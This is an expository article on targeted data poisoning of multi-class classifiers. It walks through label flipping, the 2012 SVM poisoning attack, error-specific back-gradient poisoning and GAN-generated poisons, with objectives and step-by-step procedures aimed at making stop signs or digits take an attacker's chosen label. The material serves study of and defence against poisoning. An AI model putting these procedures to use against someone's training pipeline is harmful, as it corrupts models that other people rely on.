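# Targeted poisoning in multi-class classification: pushing several classes toward one attacking label

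## What it means to poison a classifier toward a chosen label

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of the training examples for someone else's machine-learning model so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers.

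Many classifiers choose between two labels, such as spam and not spam. If an attacker makes a spam filter misclassify a spam message, the only possible wrong label is "not spam". With more than two classes, there are several possible wrong labels, and the attacker may care which one the classifier chooses. For example, an attacker might be content for a road-sign classifier to mistake stop signs for any other sign, or might want it to label both stop signs and yield signs as speed limits. The second goal is narrower and requires training data that leads the model to classify both signs under the same wrong label.

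### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier with *n* classes takes an input, say a photograph, and computes one score for each class. A function named softmax, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, sets out in full, turns the scores *s* into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

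A road-sign classifier might have four classes: stop signs (A), yield signs (B), no-parking signs (C) and speed limits (T). Given a photograph of a stop sign, a half-trained model might compute scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1 for these classes. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities of 0.53 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.20 for T, so the model predicts A.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The usual loss for neural networks is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) uses it. Here the probability is 0.53, so the loss is −ln 0.53, or about 0.63. The training program takes a batch of examples, works out which small changes to the model's parameters would lower the loss, makes them,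 and moves on to the next batch.

The formula uses the *recorded* label, whether or not it is correct. If an attacker has changed this photograph's label from A to T, the loss becomes about 1.63, and training lowers it by raising T's score. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training changes each score. The slope is the probability minus one for the recorded label and the probability itself for every other class, which gives −0.80 for T, +0.53 for A, +0.20 for B and +0.07 for C. Training therefore pushes T's score up and pushes the score of A, the correct class, down harder than those of B or C. One such example among thousands changes little, but with enough of them the model may start to classify new photographs of stop signs as speed limits.

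Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* defines accuracy only by whether the top-scoring class matches the label. A model's loss can therefore get worse while its accuracy is still improving, and poisoning can gradually raise the probability the model assigns to the attacking label T before any of its predictions change.

Developers normally divide their data into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for guiding choices during development, and a test set for measuring the finished model. Poisoning research also needs a test set because the attacker often has a validation set too. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a two-class digit classifier on 100 images, let the attacker tune the poison against 500 others, and measured the damage on about 2,000 test images per digit. The error was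 generally higher on the attacker's 500 images than on the test images, which they attributed to the smaller sample. Below, *held-out data* means correctly labelled examples that were not used to train the model or design the poisons.

A confusion matrix shows where the errors on such data go. By the convention of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, part of a widely used software library, each row is a true class and each column a predicted one. Suppose that a classifier trained on clean data gets about 95 in every 100 held-out signs right, and that an attacker then poisons the training data to push A and B toward T. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

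| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stop) | 58 | 3 | 2 | 37 |
| B (yield) | 4 | 66 | 2 | 28 |
| C (no parking) | 2 | 2 | 93 | 3 |
| T (speed limit) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

Reading along row A, the model recognises 58 of the 100 stop signs and takes 37 for speed limits. Reading down column T, it answers "speed limit" 164 times and is wrong in 68 of them. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and come to 313 out of 400, an accuracy of 78%. That figure alone would fit a model that is merely bad, with errors scattered everywhere. The T column gives the attack away. (With 100 signs of each kind, counts and percentages are the same thing. Where classes differ in size, one has to divide each row by its total first.)

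A and B are the *victim classes*, whose examples the attacker wants the model to misclassify. T is the *attacking label*, which the attacker wants the model to give those examples. C is a *bystander class*, neither a victim class nor the attacking label, and the attack in this example mostly doesn't affect it.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

A training example has two parts, an input and a label, and an attacker may be able to change either or both. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by which parts they change. Label flipping changes the label on a photograph of a stop sign and leaves the photograph as it was. A clean-label attack alters the photograph, ideally too slightly for anyone to notice, and keeps a label that a human would call correct. Most attacks that use a trigger, a pattern the attacker later adds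 to inputs, change both the input and the label.

Which of these is realistic depends on who labels the data. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) remark that attackers do not typically control the labels. But one of their examples is PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that let users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so a dishonest user could supply wrong labels directly. Malware databases are closer to the clean-label case because, as NIST notes, anyone may submit a file but antivirus software or some other outside process labels it.

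Attacks also differ in whether they add examples or alter existing ones. Biggio and colleagues considered adding examples more practical, because an attacker can rarely access an existing training database but can often contribute to one. Other work assumes more access. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker replaces a randomly chosen share of the existing examples with poisoned versions of them. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers attackers who can change each example only within fixed bounds and attackers who can replace some examples with anything.

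Whether the attacker relabels existing images or adds new ones affects the proportion of poisoned data. Suppose the road-sign data has 1,000 training images per class. An attacker who relabels 100 stop signs as speed limits has poisoned 2.5% of the data, and 10% of the stop signs now carry the label T. An attacker who adds 100 new stop signs with the label T has poisoned 2.4% of a slightly larger set, and 9% of the stop signs carry that label. The two methods hardly differ at 100 poisoned images, but at 1,000, relabelling leaves no correctly labelled stop signs, while adding leaves as many correctly labelled as mislabelled.

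*SAGE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. For a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. The standard measure of an attacker's budget is the *poisoning rate*, the share of all training examples that are poisons. However, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the same rate can produce quite different success on datasets of different sizes, so poisoning rates are of little use for comparison without the dataset sizes.

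Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and grey-box covers everything in between. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), for instance, the attacker knows the family of models the developer will use but not the training procedure, the loss or the weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues defend assuming full knowledge as a worst case that gives an upper bound on the damage, but they also consider attackers who must collect substitute data or train a substitute model. Simple label flipping needs none of this. Tolpegin and colleagues study malicious participants who relabel every example of one class in their own data and know nothing about the model's design.

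### One input, one trigger, or whole classes

Poisoning attacks that want particular mistakes fall into three groups, according to which inputs the model is to get wrong.

An attacker may target only one input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a particular email from a competitor. The attacker has to know that input beforehand, and the model's behaviour on all other inputs should stay the same. Ordinary tests therefore reveal almost none of the damage, but the attack is also narrow. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that poisons designed for one image should not be expected to work on other images of the same class.

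A trigger lets the attacker target more inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. The attack works on any stop sign the attacker can put the sticker on. The model performs normally without the sticker, so the developer's tests don't reveal the attack.

The third kind of attack, the main subject here, targets ordinary inputs of whole classes, as in the confusion matrix above. The attacker does not need to alter the stop signs the model will be given, or know in advance which ones they will be. However, the attack is easier to notice, because testing the model on any held-out stop sign could reveal it. Gu and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier attack that poisoned 10% of the data and caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time. They argued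 that a validation set would reveal the poor performance, so nobody would use the model.

That is persuasive only if someone looks at the classes separately. Tolpegin and colleagues worked with federated learning, an arrangement in which many participants train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates. When 40% of participants relabelled their dogs as cats, the final model recognised no dogs at all, and yet its overall accuracy over ten classes had gone from 78.3% to 74.4%. A developer who watched only the headline number might well have blamed a bad training run. (Forty percent is a lot of dishonest participants, so the example shows how little accuracy reveals and not how easy the attack is.)

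The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that an attack without a trigger could target a collection of images instead of one, and NIST describes attacks on subpopulations, groups of inputs that share some features but need not make up a class. The common textbook categories fit whole-class attacks rather badly, though. Cinà and colleagues divide the field into indiscriminate attacks, which damage the model generally, targeted attacks on a specific set of inputs, and backdoor attacks, which use triggers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) treats label flipping as the general-damage method and triggers as the targeted one. But label flipping can also target particular classes, as when an attacker relabels stop signs and yield signs as speed limits.

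### Who or what is the "target"?

The literature commonly uses the word *target* in two opposite senses, for the victim of an attack and for the label the attacker wants. In Shafahi and colleagues' usage, the "target instance" is the input that the model is meant to get wrong, the "target class" is that input's true class, and the "base class" is the label the attacker wants. Tolpegin and colleagues instead use "target class" for the label the attacker wants. NIST uses both senses in one document, with "targeted samples" for the victims and "target class" for the label that a trigger brings about.

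Zhao and Lao (2020) call the attacker's desired label the "supplanter class" in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*. The main variants compare as follows.

| Source | Name for the victim | Name for the attacking label |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | attacked class | attacking class |
| Shafahi and colleagues | target instance, target class | base class |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | target image, target class | often the base class |
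| Tolpegin and colleagues | source class | target class |
| *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* | any input with the trigger | target class |
| Zhao and Lao | victim class | supplanter class |

"Targeted" also has several meanings. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, it means that the attacker has one test input in mind. Tolpegin and colleagues use it for attacks on particular classes, and Gu and colleagues for attacks in which the attacker specifies the output. To avoid this ambiguity, Muñoz-González and colleagues kept "targeted" for the choice of victims and introduced a separate term, "error specificity", for whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label or any wrong label. But Zhao and Lao use "error-generic" for an attack that sends every input to one chosen label, which Muñoz-González and colleagues would call error-specific.

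## The two-class attack of 2012: one attacking class and one attacked class

The terms "attacking class" and "attacked class" come from a 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues, who poisoned a support vector machine, a two-class classifier. They wrote that earlier poisoning research had dealt only with simple anomaly detectors. In 2022 the paper won a Test of Time award, and the award committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022).

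The attacker in the paper wants to cause as many mistakes as possible, in either direction. But a poison has to carry one of the two labels (the attacking label), and the paper calls the class with that label the attacking class. The other class is the attacked class, which is the only possible victim class.

### How a support vector machine draws its boundary

In its simplest form, a support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each feature of an input by a learned weight, adds a constant *b*, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the resulting score *f(x)*. Inputs with a score of zero form the boundary between the classes. Training aims for a boundary with a wide margin, a strip on either side containing as few training examples as possible. Examples may fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, but they incur a penalty called the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f(x)*), where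 *y* is the recorded label. For an example labelled +1, the loss is 0 if the score is 2, 0.6 if it is 0.4, and 1.5 if it is −0.5. A setting *C* determines how heavily these losses count against the width of the margin.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a book chapter that retells and extends the attack, explains that the learned weights are a sum over the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a number α between 0 and *C*. Correctly classified examples outside the margin have an α of 0, so deleting them would change nothing. Those exactly on the margin's edge generally have an α between 0 and *C*, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side have an α of *C*. A mislabelled image will usually be in this last group, so it has the largest α that training allows. The attacker can still increase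 the poison's effect by changing the image itself, because the limit applies only to α.

### Moving one poison uphill

The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and also has a validation set of *m* examples from the same source. The aim is to find the poison *x<sub>c</sub>* that gives the highest total hinge loss on the validation set:

$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

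Here *f* with the subscript *x<sub>c</sub>* is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the poison. The poison appears in the sum only through its effect on training, so every candidate poison implies a newly trained model. To make an SVM mistake handwritten 7s for 1s, the attacker would proceed as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a training image of a 7 and label the copy "1".
3. Retrain the SVM with the copy included.
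4. Work out how the validation loss would change if each pixel of the copy changed slightly.
5. Change the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss has almost stopped rising.

The attack changes only the image, and the label stays "1". If the copy starts too close to the genuine 1s, it may move to a point where its label fits well. Its α then falls to zero, it no longer affects the boundary, and the search stalls.

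Step 4 would be slow by trial and error, since a digit image has 784 pixels and each would need its own retraining. Biggio and colleagues avoid this by using a property of the trained SVM. Every example on the edge of the margin satisfies *y f(x)* = 1 exactly. If the attacker moves the poison slightly, the α values of these edge examples and the constant *b* must shift to keep that equality true. For a very small move, the shifts satisfy the following equation for every edge example *i*:

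$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{edge}} Q_{ij}\,\Delta\alpha_j \;+\; \alpha_c\,\Delta Q_{ic} \;+\; y_i\,\Delta b \;=\; 0$$

*Q<sub>ij</sub>* measures the similarity of examples *i* and *j* (their dot product), with a minus sign if their labels differ. The middle term is the disturbance from moving the poison, and the other two are the adjustments that cancel it. One more equation keeps the α values of the two classes in balance. With 20 edge examples, that makes 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. Solving them shows how the boundary responds to a small move, without any retraining, and a move half as large produces half the response. This is why the trained solution changes smoothly as the poison moves. (The gradient formula in the Biggio and colleagues conference version lacks a factor that their later online version restores, which matters to anyone implementing it.)

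The smoothness lasts only while no training example moves between the three groups, such as from the edge of the margin to its inside. Cauwenberghs and Poggio introduced the technique in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* to add training examples to an SVM one at a time. Their algorithm calculates how far it can go before an example changes group, updates the groups, and continues. Biggio and colleagues instead take many tiny steps and update the solution after each one.

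The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. In either case, it produces an input that the attacker could submit. Earlier attacks on such models had produced only points in the model's internal feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn into inputs.

The search raises the loss in small steps, so it can stop at a minor peak, since the loss may have several. To check for this, Biggio and colleagues generated two clouds of points in a plane, with 25 training points in each, and retrained the SVM with the poison at positions throughout a square. The search found a good local maximum, though not necessarily the best one. With a straight boundary, the loss can grow without limit as the poison moves outward, so the search ended in a corner of the permitted area. The damage one poison can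 do therefore depends partly on how extreme an input the developer's system will accept.

### One poison among a hundred images

The main experiments used three pairs of classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacks turned 7s toward 1s, 9s toward 8s, and 4s toward 0s. In the runs the paper shows, which used 100 training and 500 validation images, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

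The poisons came to look like a mixture of the two digits. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the bottom of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that suggested a 0. The attack assumes that the attacker controls the poison's label, which Biggio and colleagues call an important practical limitation. If someone else labelled the images, they might not call the altered 7 a 1.

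Each attack began as a random label flip, a copied image with the wrong label, so the experiments also compared optimised poisons with random flips. The optimised poisons did much more damage than the flips they started from. However, Biggio and colleagues disclose in the 2014 chapter that each single-poison result was the best of five attempts from different starting images. A real attacker could also keep the best of five, but a fair comparison would then use the most damaging of several random flips.

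They also added several poisons with the same label, one after another, and averaged the results over many random training and validation sets. The error rose steadily as the poisons' share of the training data grew to about 8%. Without the restarts, poisons had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the 15–20% error that one selected poison had caused. The results varied considerably between runs, which the 2012 paper attributes to the small datasets.

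Later work found that much of this damage can be done without the gradient calculation. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, reran the attack on 9 versus 8 and 4 versus 0 with 400 training images. They compared it with a method that needs less computation, which builds images as typical as possible of one class and gives them the other label, without retraining the SVM. This second method did about as well, and better when *C* was high. Its poisoned images look nothing like the blurred digits of 2012, so very different images can do similar harm.

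Nor does a large attack need much variety. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, proved that if some set of poisons can produce a given two-class SVM, then poisons at only two distinct points, one for each label, can produce it too. The attacker repeats these two points as often as necessary and needs no more poisons in total than before. (The proof assumes that the permitted inputs for each class form a fixed convex region, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points.)

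The main 2012 result is harder to reproduce on larger training sets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticised early evaluations for using very small samples of MNIST and not comparing competing attacks. They tested four newer attacks on linear SVMs, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. When the task was to tell 1 from 7, even the best attack raised the error by less than 4 percentage points. Koh and colleagues list 13,007 training images for that task, so 3% is about 390 poisons, whereas the 2012 attack used one. The same proportion of poisons added about 9 points when the task was to tell dogs from fish, and more than 30 on a set of spam emails.

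Suya and colleagues attribute such differences to how well separated and compact the classes are, and to how much room the attacker has for placing poisons. An attacker can choose far more extreme examples in the spam data because word counts, as Koh and colleagues define them, have no upper limit, while pixel values do. The 2012 experiments show that one poison can seriously damage an SVM trained on 100 images, but they are weak evidence about larger datasets.

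### What two classes hide

An SVM trained only on 7s and 1s has one possible wrong label for a 7, so if it misclassifies 30% of the 7s, it labels that 30% as 1s. The error rate on the attacked class therefore equals the rate at which its examples receive the attacking label, and an attacker who maximises one also maximises the other.

In the four-class road-sign example above, the poisoned model misclassified 42 of the 100 stop signs but labeled only 37 of them as speed limits. It could have misclassified the same 42 and labeled none of them as speed limits. That outcome is impossible with two classes, so Muñoz-González and colleagues consider attacks that aim for a specific wrong label plausible only with more than two classes.

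The equality applies to the victim class alone, and the 2012 paper reports the error over both classes together. Suppose a test set has 100 7s and 100 1s, and the poisoned SVM gets 18% of them wrong, or 36 images. Perhaps it labels 36 of the 7s as 1s and makes no mistakes on the 1s, in which case it answers "1" 136 times. Or it may get 18 of each digit wrong and answer "1" exactly 100 times, with no overall lean toward the attacking label. The paper's error rates fit either case. Its term "attacking class" describes the label on the poison, and the experiments did not measure how far predictions moved toward that label. (Measuring this on held-out data raises problems of its own, including the gap between validation and test error.)

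### Which parts work with more classes

The attack's overall structure does not depend on having two classes. With more classes, the attacker can still choose a poison by its effect on validation loss after retraining, keep its label fixed, and improve the poisons one at a time. The smoothness argument also extends to other models. In the general form given by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the slope of the training loss is zero for every parameter at the end of training, so when the poison moves, the parameters must shift to keep the slope at zero. This holds under fairly mild conditions if the training loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. Softmax classifiers without hidden layers have a convex training loss for any number of classes, but neural networks in general do not.

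More classes make the calculation slower. In the general form, the attacker has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A linear model of MNIST digits has 785 parameters for two classes and 7,850 for ten, so direct inversion would take about 1,000 times as long with ten classes, although some methods avoid the inversion.

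The 2012 attack's treatment of labels does not carry over to more than two classes. With two classes, a flipped label has only one possible value, but with ten digits a copied 7 could be given any of nine wrong labels. The hinge loss in the attacker's objective also assumes that every label is +1 or −1. Cinà and colleagues left the 2012 algorithm out of their three-class experiments because it is suited only to two classes. Replacing the hinge loss with a multi-class loss would let the method run, but maximising that loss only makes the correct label less likely. An attacker who wants 7s classified as 1s rather than 4s or 9s has to include that preference in the objective.

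## From two classes to many: choosing which wrong label the model gives

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues built a preference for particular wrong labels into the attacker's objective. Earlier researchers had poisoned only two-class learners, and they usually described an attacker by whose inputs the attacker wanted misclassified, without specifying which wrong label the model should give. Error specificity added this detail by separating error-specific attackers, who want a particular wrong label, from error-generic ones, who accept any.

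Whose inputs and which wrong label are separate choices, so the road-sign classifier faces at least four kinds of attack:

| Signs the attacker cares about | Error-generic goal | Error-specific goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs only | Stop signs get any label but "stop" | Stop signs get the label "speed limit" |
| All signs | Every sign gets some wrong label | Every sign gets a wrong label that the attacker has picked for it |

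The error-specific goal is harder to reach. An attacker who wants a stop sign labeled "speed limit" fails if the model labels it "yield", while either label would satisfy an error-generic attacker. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes the same point about attacks on single images, saying that requiring a particular label is strictly stronger than requiring misclassification.

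### One training problem inside another

Both kinds of attack have the same two-level structure. The developer trains a model on the clean data *D* plus the poisons *P*, and the attacker chooses *P* by looking at how the trained model does on a validation set *V*. For an error-generic attack, the attacker solves

$$\max_{P}\; L\big(V, \hat{w}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w}(P) = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup P,\, w)$$

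The part on the right is ordinary training, which finds the parameters *w* that minimize the training loss. The part on the left is the attacker's problem of finding the poisons that maximize the trained model's loss on correctly labelled validation examples. With two classes and the hinge loss, this is exactly the 2012 attack on support vector machines. For more classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues used cross-entropy with softmax.

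For an error-specific attack, the attacker makes a copy of the validation set, *V′*, with the same inputs but the labels that the attacker would like the model to give. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{P}\; L\big(V', \hat{w}(P)\big)$$

with the training problem unchanged. The maximum has become a minimum because the attacker now wants the model to do well, though on the wrong labels.

These objectives can favour different poisons. Suppose that two candidate sets of poisons lead to two different models, and that the attacker tries both models on a photograph of a stop sign (the numbers are invented):

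| | Stop (A) | Yield (B) | No parking (C) | Speed limit (T) | Loss on label A | Loss on label T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 3.51 |
| Second model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

An error-generic attacker prefers the first model, which has the higher loss on the true label, but an error-specific attacker who wants the model to predict "speed limit" prefers the second.

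The two objectives also differ once an attack has begun to succeed. The loss on the true label has no upper limit, so an error-generic attacker can keep raising the total by making the model more confident about a sign it already gets wrong. The loss on the attacker's label cannot go below zero, so once the model gives a stop sign a 95% probability of being a speed limit, the attacker can gain little more from that sign. Most of the remaining gain comes from signs to which the model does not yet give the attacker's label.

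### Several victim classes and one attacking label

Muñoz-González and colleagues do not write out the case of several victim classes, but it follows from their formula. The attacker relabels the validation examples of every victim class as T and leaves all other labels alone. (They do mention that some labels in *V′* may stay correct, so that the system otherwise keeps working normally.) Let *S* be the validation examples from the victim classes and *R* the rest, which includes the bystander classes and the genuine examples of T. Splitting the loss on *V′* into these two groups, and giving each group its own weight, yields

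$$J(P) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} -\ln p_T(x) \;+\; \mu \cdot \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(x,\,y) \in R} -\ln p_y(x)$$

where the probabilities *p* come from the model trained on the poisoned data. The attacker looks for the poisons that make *J* smallest. The first term falls as the model gives the victim classes the attacking label, and the second stays low as long as the model gets everything else right.

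The weights λ and μ are an addition to the 2017 formula, which counts every validation example equally. Equal counting amounts to setting λ and μ to the two groups' shares of the validation set. In the four-class road-sign example, where stop and yield signs are the victims, both weights would be one half if each sign had the same number of examples. With one victim class out of ten, λ would be 0.1 and μ 0.9, so the attacker would put nine times as much weight on protecting the other classes as on moving the victim.

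The attacker's choice of poisons can depend on the ratio of the weights. Suppose an aggressive set of poisons lowers the average loss on the victims to 0.4 but raises the average loss on everything else to 1.2, while a more careful set gives 0.9 and 0.2. With λ = μ = 1, the totals are 1.6 and 1.1, so the attacker prefers the careful set. If μ drops to 0.25 while λ stays at 1, the totals become 0.7 and 0.95, and the aggressive set is better. The attacker would be indifferent at μ = 0.5.

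If μ is zero, the attacker doesn't care what happens to bystanders. A model that labelled every photograph "speed limit" would then meet the attacker's objective perfectly, although it would be useless as a classifier and easy to notice. Real poisons may not push the model that far, because it still learns to recognise no-parking signs from the clean training data. But nothing in the attacker's objective prevents the model from giving every photograph the same label, and some attacks are designed to make it do so.

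With two classes, A and T, every misclassified example of A gets the label T. If the attacker counts mistakes instead of using logarithms, minimising the victim term is the same as maximising the error rate on A. The 2012 attack also counted errors on the other class, so the attacker must flip the validation labels of both classes to reproduce it fully. A model that makes 30 mistakes on 200 correctly labelled examples makes 170 when those labels are flipped, and each extra mistake on the correct labels means one fewer on the flipped ones. With cross-entropy or the hinge loss, lowering an example's loss on the flipped label still never lowers its loss on the correct label, but these losses weigh the examples differently, so the best poisons need not be identical.

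With several victim classes, cross-entropy also affects how evenly the attack spreads. Suppose one set of poisons gives stop signs a 0.9 probability of being speed limits and yield signs only 0.01, while another gives both 0.4. The average probability is higher in the first case, but the average loss is 2.36, compared with 0.92 in the second. The objective therefore favours moving both classes partway over moving one almost completely. However, a probability of 0.4 changes the prediction only if every other class has a lower probability. If the model gives "stop" 0.5, it will still answer "stop", so an attacker can improve *J* without causing any more misclassifications.

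### Following training backwards

As in the 2012 attack, a change to a pixel of a poisoned image affects the attacker's objective only through the trained parameters. It is easy to calculate how the objective depends on the parameters, but hard to calculate how the trained parameters depend on the pixel.

The older method needs to invert a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. For the largest network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked, which had more than 450,000 parameters, the matrix would have about 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The conjugate gradient method avoids building the matrix, but the calculation still assumes that training has continued until the slope of the training loss is almost exactly zero. Developers often stop training neural networks before that point.

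Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced this with back-gradient optimisation, which Domke and then Maclaurin and colleagues had developed for other purposes, such as tuning the settings of a training program. It treats training as a fixed number of small steps and works back through them:

1. Train the model for a set number of steps. Each step moves the parameters *w* against the slope of the training loss, multiplied by a step size η.
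2. Calculate the slope *g* of the attacker's objective with respect to the final parameters. Start a running total *h*, the slope with respect to the poison, at zero.
3. Go to the last training step. Calculate how a change in the poison would have altered that step, multiply by *g*, and add the result to *h*.
4. Adjust *g* so that it describes the effect of the parameters as they stood before that step.
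5. Undo the step to recover the earlier parameters, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the start of training.
6. Change the poison slightly in the direction of *h* for an error-generic attack, or in the opposite direction for an error-specific one. Then train again.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, g\, \nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L}, \qquad g \leftarrow g - \eta\, g\, \nabla_w \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$$

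A model with a single parameter shows why this works. Let *w* start at 0 and let the training loss be ½(*w* − *x*)², where *x* is the poison. With η = 0.1, each training step moves *w* a tenth of the remaining distance to *x*, so *w* is 0.1*x* after one step and 0.19*x* after two. If the attacker wants *w* to be large, *g* starts at 1. Going back over the second step gives *h* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.9, and going back over the first gives *h* = 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. This is correct, since raising *x* by 1 raises the final *w* by 0.19.

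With 60 steps instead of two, *h* is 0.998, compared with 1 for a fully trained model, so a short training run can give nearly the same slope as a complete one. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 60 steps for their digit experiments. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps. The method needs only a training procedure that updates the parameters smoothly.

Step 5 saves memory because the attacker doesn't have to store the parameters from every step, but it is only approximate for ordinary gradient descent. The forward step used the slope at the earlier parameters, which the attacker no longer has, so the algorithm uses the slope at the later ones. In the example above, with *x* = 1, undoing the first step gives *w* = 0.01 instead of 0. Such errors can add up over a long training run.

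The rest of the procedure follows the 2012 attack, with fixed labels and one poison at a time.

### What the 2017 experiments showed

The first demonstration used three clusters of coloured points in a plane and a softmax classifier without hidden layers. In the error-specific version, the attacker wanted the classifier to label red points blue and keep the labels of all other points, so both terms of *J* were present. The attacker added a single poisoning point labelled "blue". Muñoz-González and colleagues mapped the attacker's objective for every position of this point, first using the smooth loss and then using a count of errors. The two maps were similar, so they concluded that the smooth loss was a good approximation. The example illustrates the method but gives little indication of how many images a real attack would need, because its data are so simple.

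They then attacked the same type of classifier on all ten digits of MNIST. The error-generic experiment used ten random splits, each with 1,000 training, 1,000 validation and 8,000 test images. Each poison began as a copy of a training image with a random wrong label. Adding 60 poisons, just under 6% of the training data, almost doubled the test error. Random label flips did much less damage. The error rose by a similar amount for most digits, although 5s were easier to poison than some others.

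In the error-specific experiment, the attacker aimed to make the classifier label 8s as 3s. Each of the ten splits had 1,000 images for training, 4,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The poisons began as copies of 3s and 8s with their labels swapped. The attacker added up to 40 of them, just under 4% of the training data, and the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%. Most of the additional errors were 8s labeled as 3s. The error rate on 3s rose slightly, and the other digits were largely unaffected.

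That percentage makes the attack look smaller than it was. The 1,000 training images covered ten digits, so only about 100 were genuine 8s, and the 40 poisons equalled roughly 40% of the victim class. The classifier was also weak before the attack, when it misclassified a fifth of the 8s.

The attacker's validation set in this experiment contained only 8s labeled "3". This corresponds to μ = 0, so the attacker's objective did not protect the bystander classes, but the attack did them little harm. A likely reason is that the clean images still outnumbered the poisons by 25 to 1 and all the poisons started as 3s or 8s. A larger attack, or one with several victim classes, might harm the bystanders more. The experiment had only one victim class, so it provides no direct evidence about pushing several classes toward the same label.

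Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried the method on a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. They limited the task to the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and 10 poisons, and aimed to cause errors of any kind. Back-gradients let them calculate poisons for the whole network, but the poisons barely changed its error rate. The same number of poisons raised the error of the simpler softmax classifier from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

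### The cost of larger training sets

Two years later, in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues tried to produce poisons in bulk. They trained three neural networks together: a generator that produces poisons, a discriminator that separates them from genuine images, and a classifier that stands in for the developer's. The generator learns to produce poisons that damage the classifier but that the discriminator can't detect, and a single setting controls the weight given to each aim.

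Their error-specific experiment aimed to make a ten-class classifier label 3s as 5s. They generated the poisons using a stand-in classifier with only those two classes, leaving out the bystander digits. Every misclassified 3 was therefore labelled a 5, so the attacker's objective didn't need to specify the wrong label. They then tested the poisons against a neural network trained on 10,000 images of all ten digits. With 4% poisons, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. That is a smaller shift than in 2017, but the training set was ten times as large and the poisons had to resemble genuine images. This experiment also had only one victim class.

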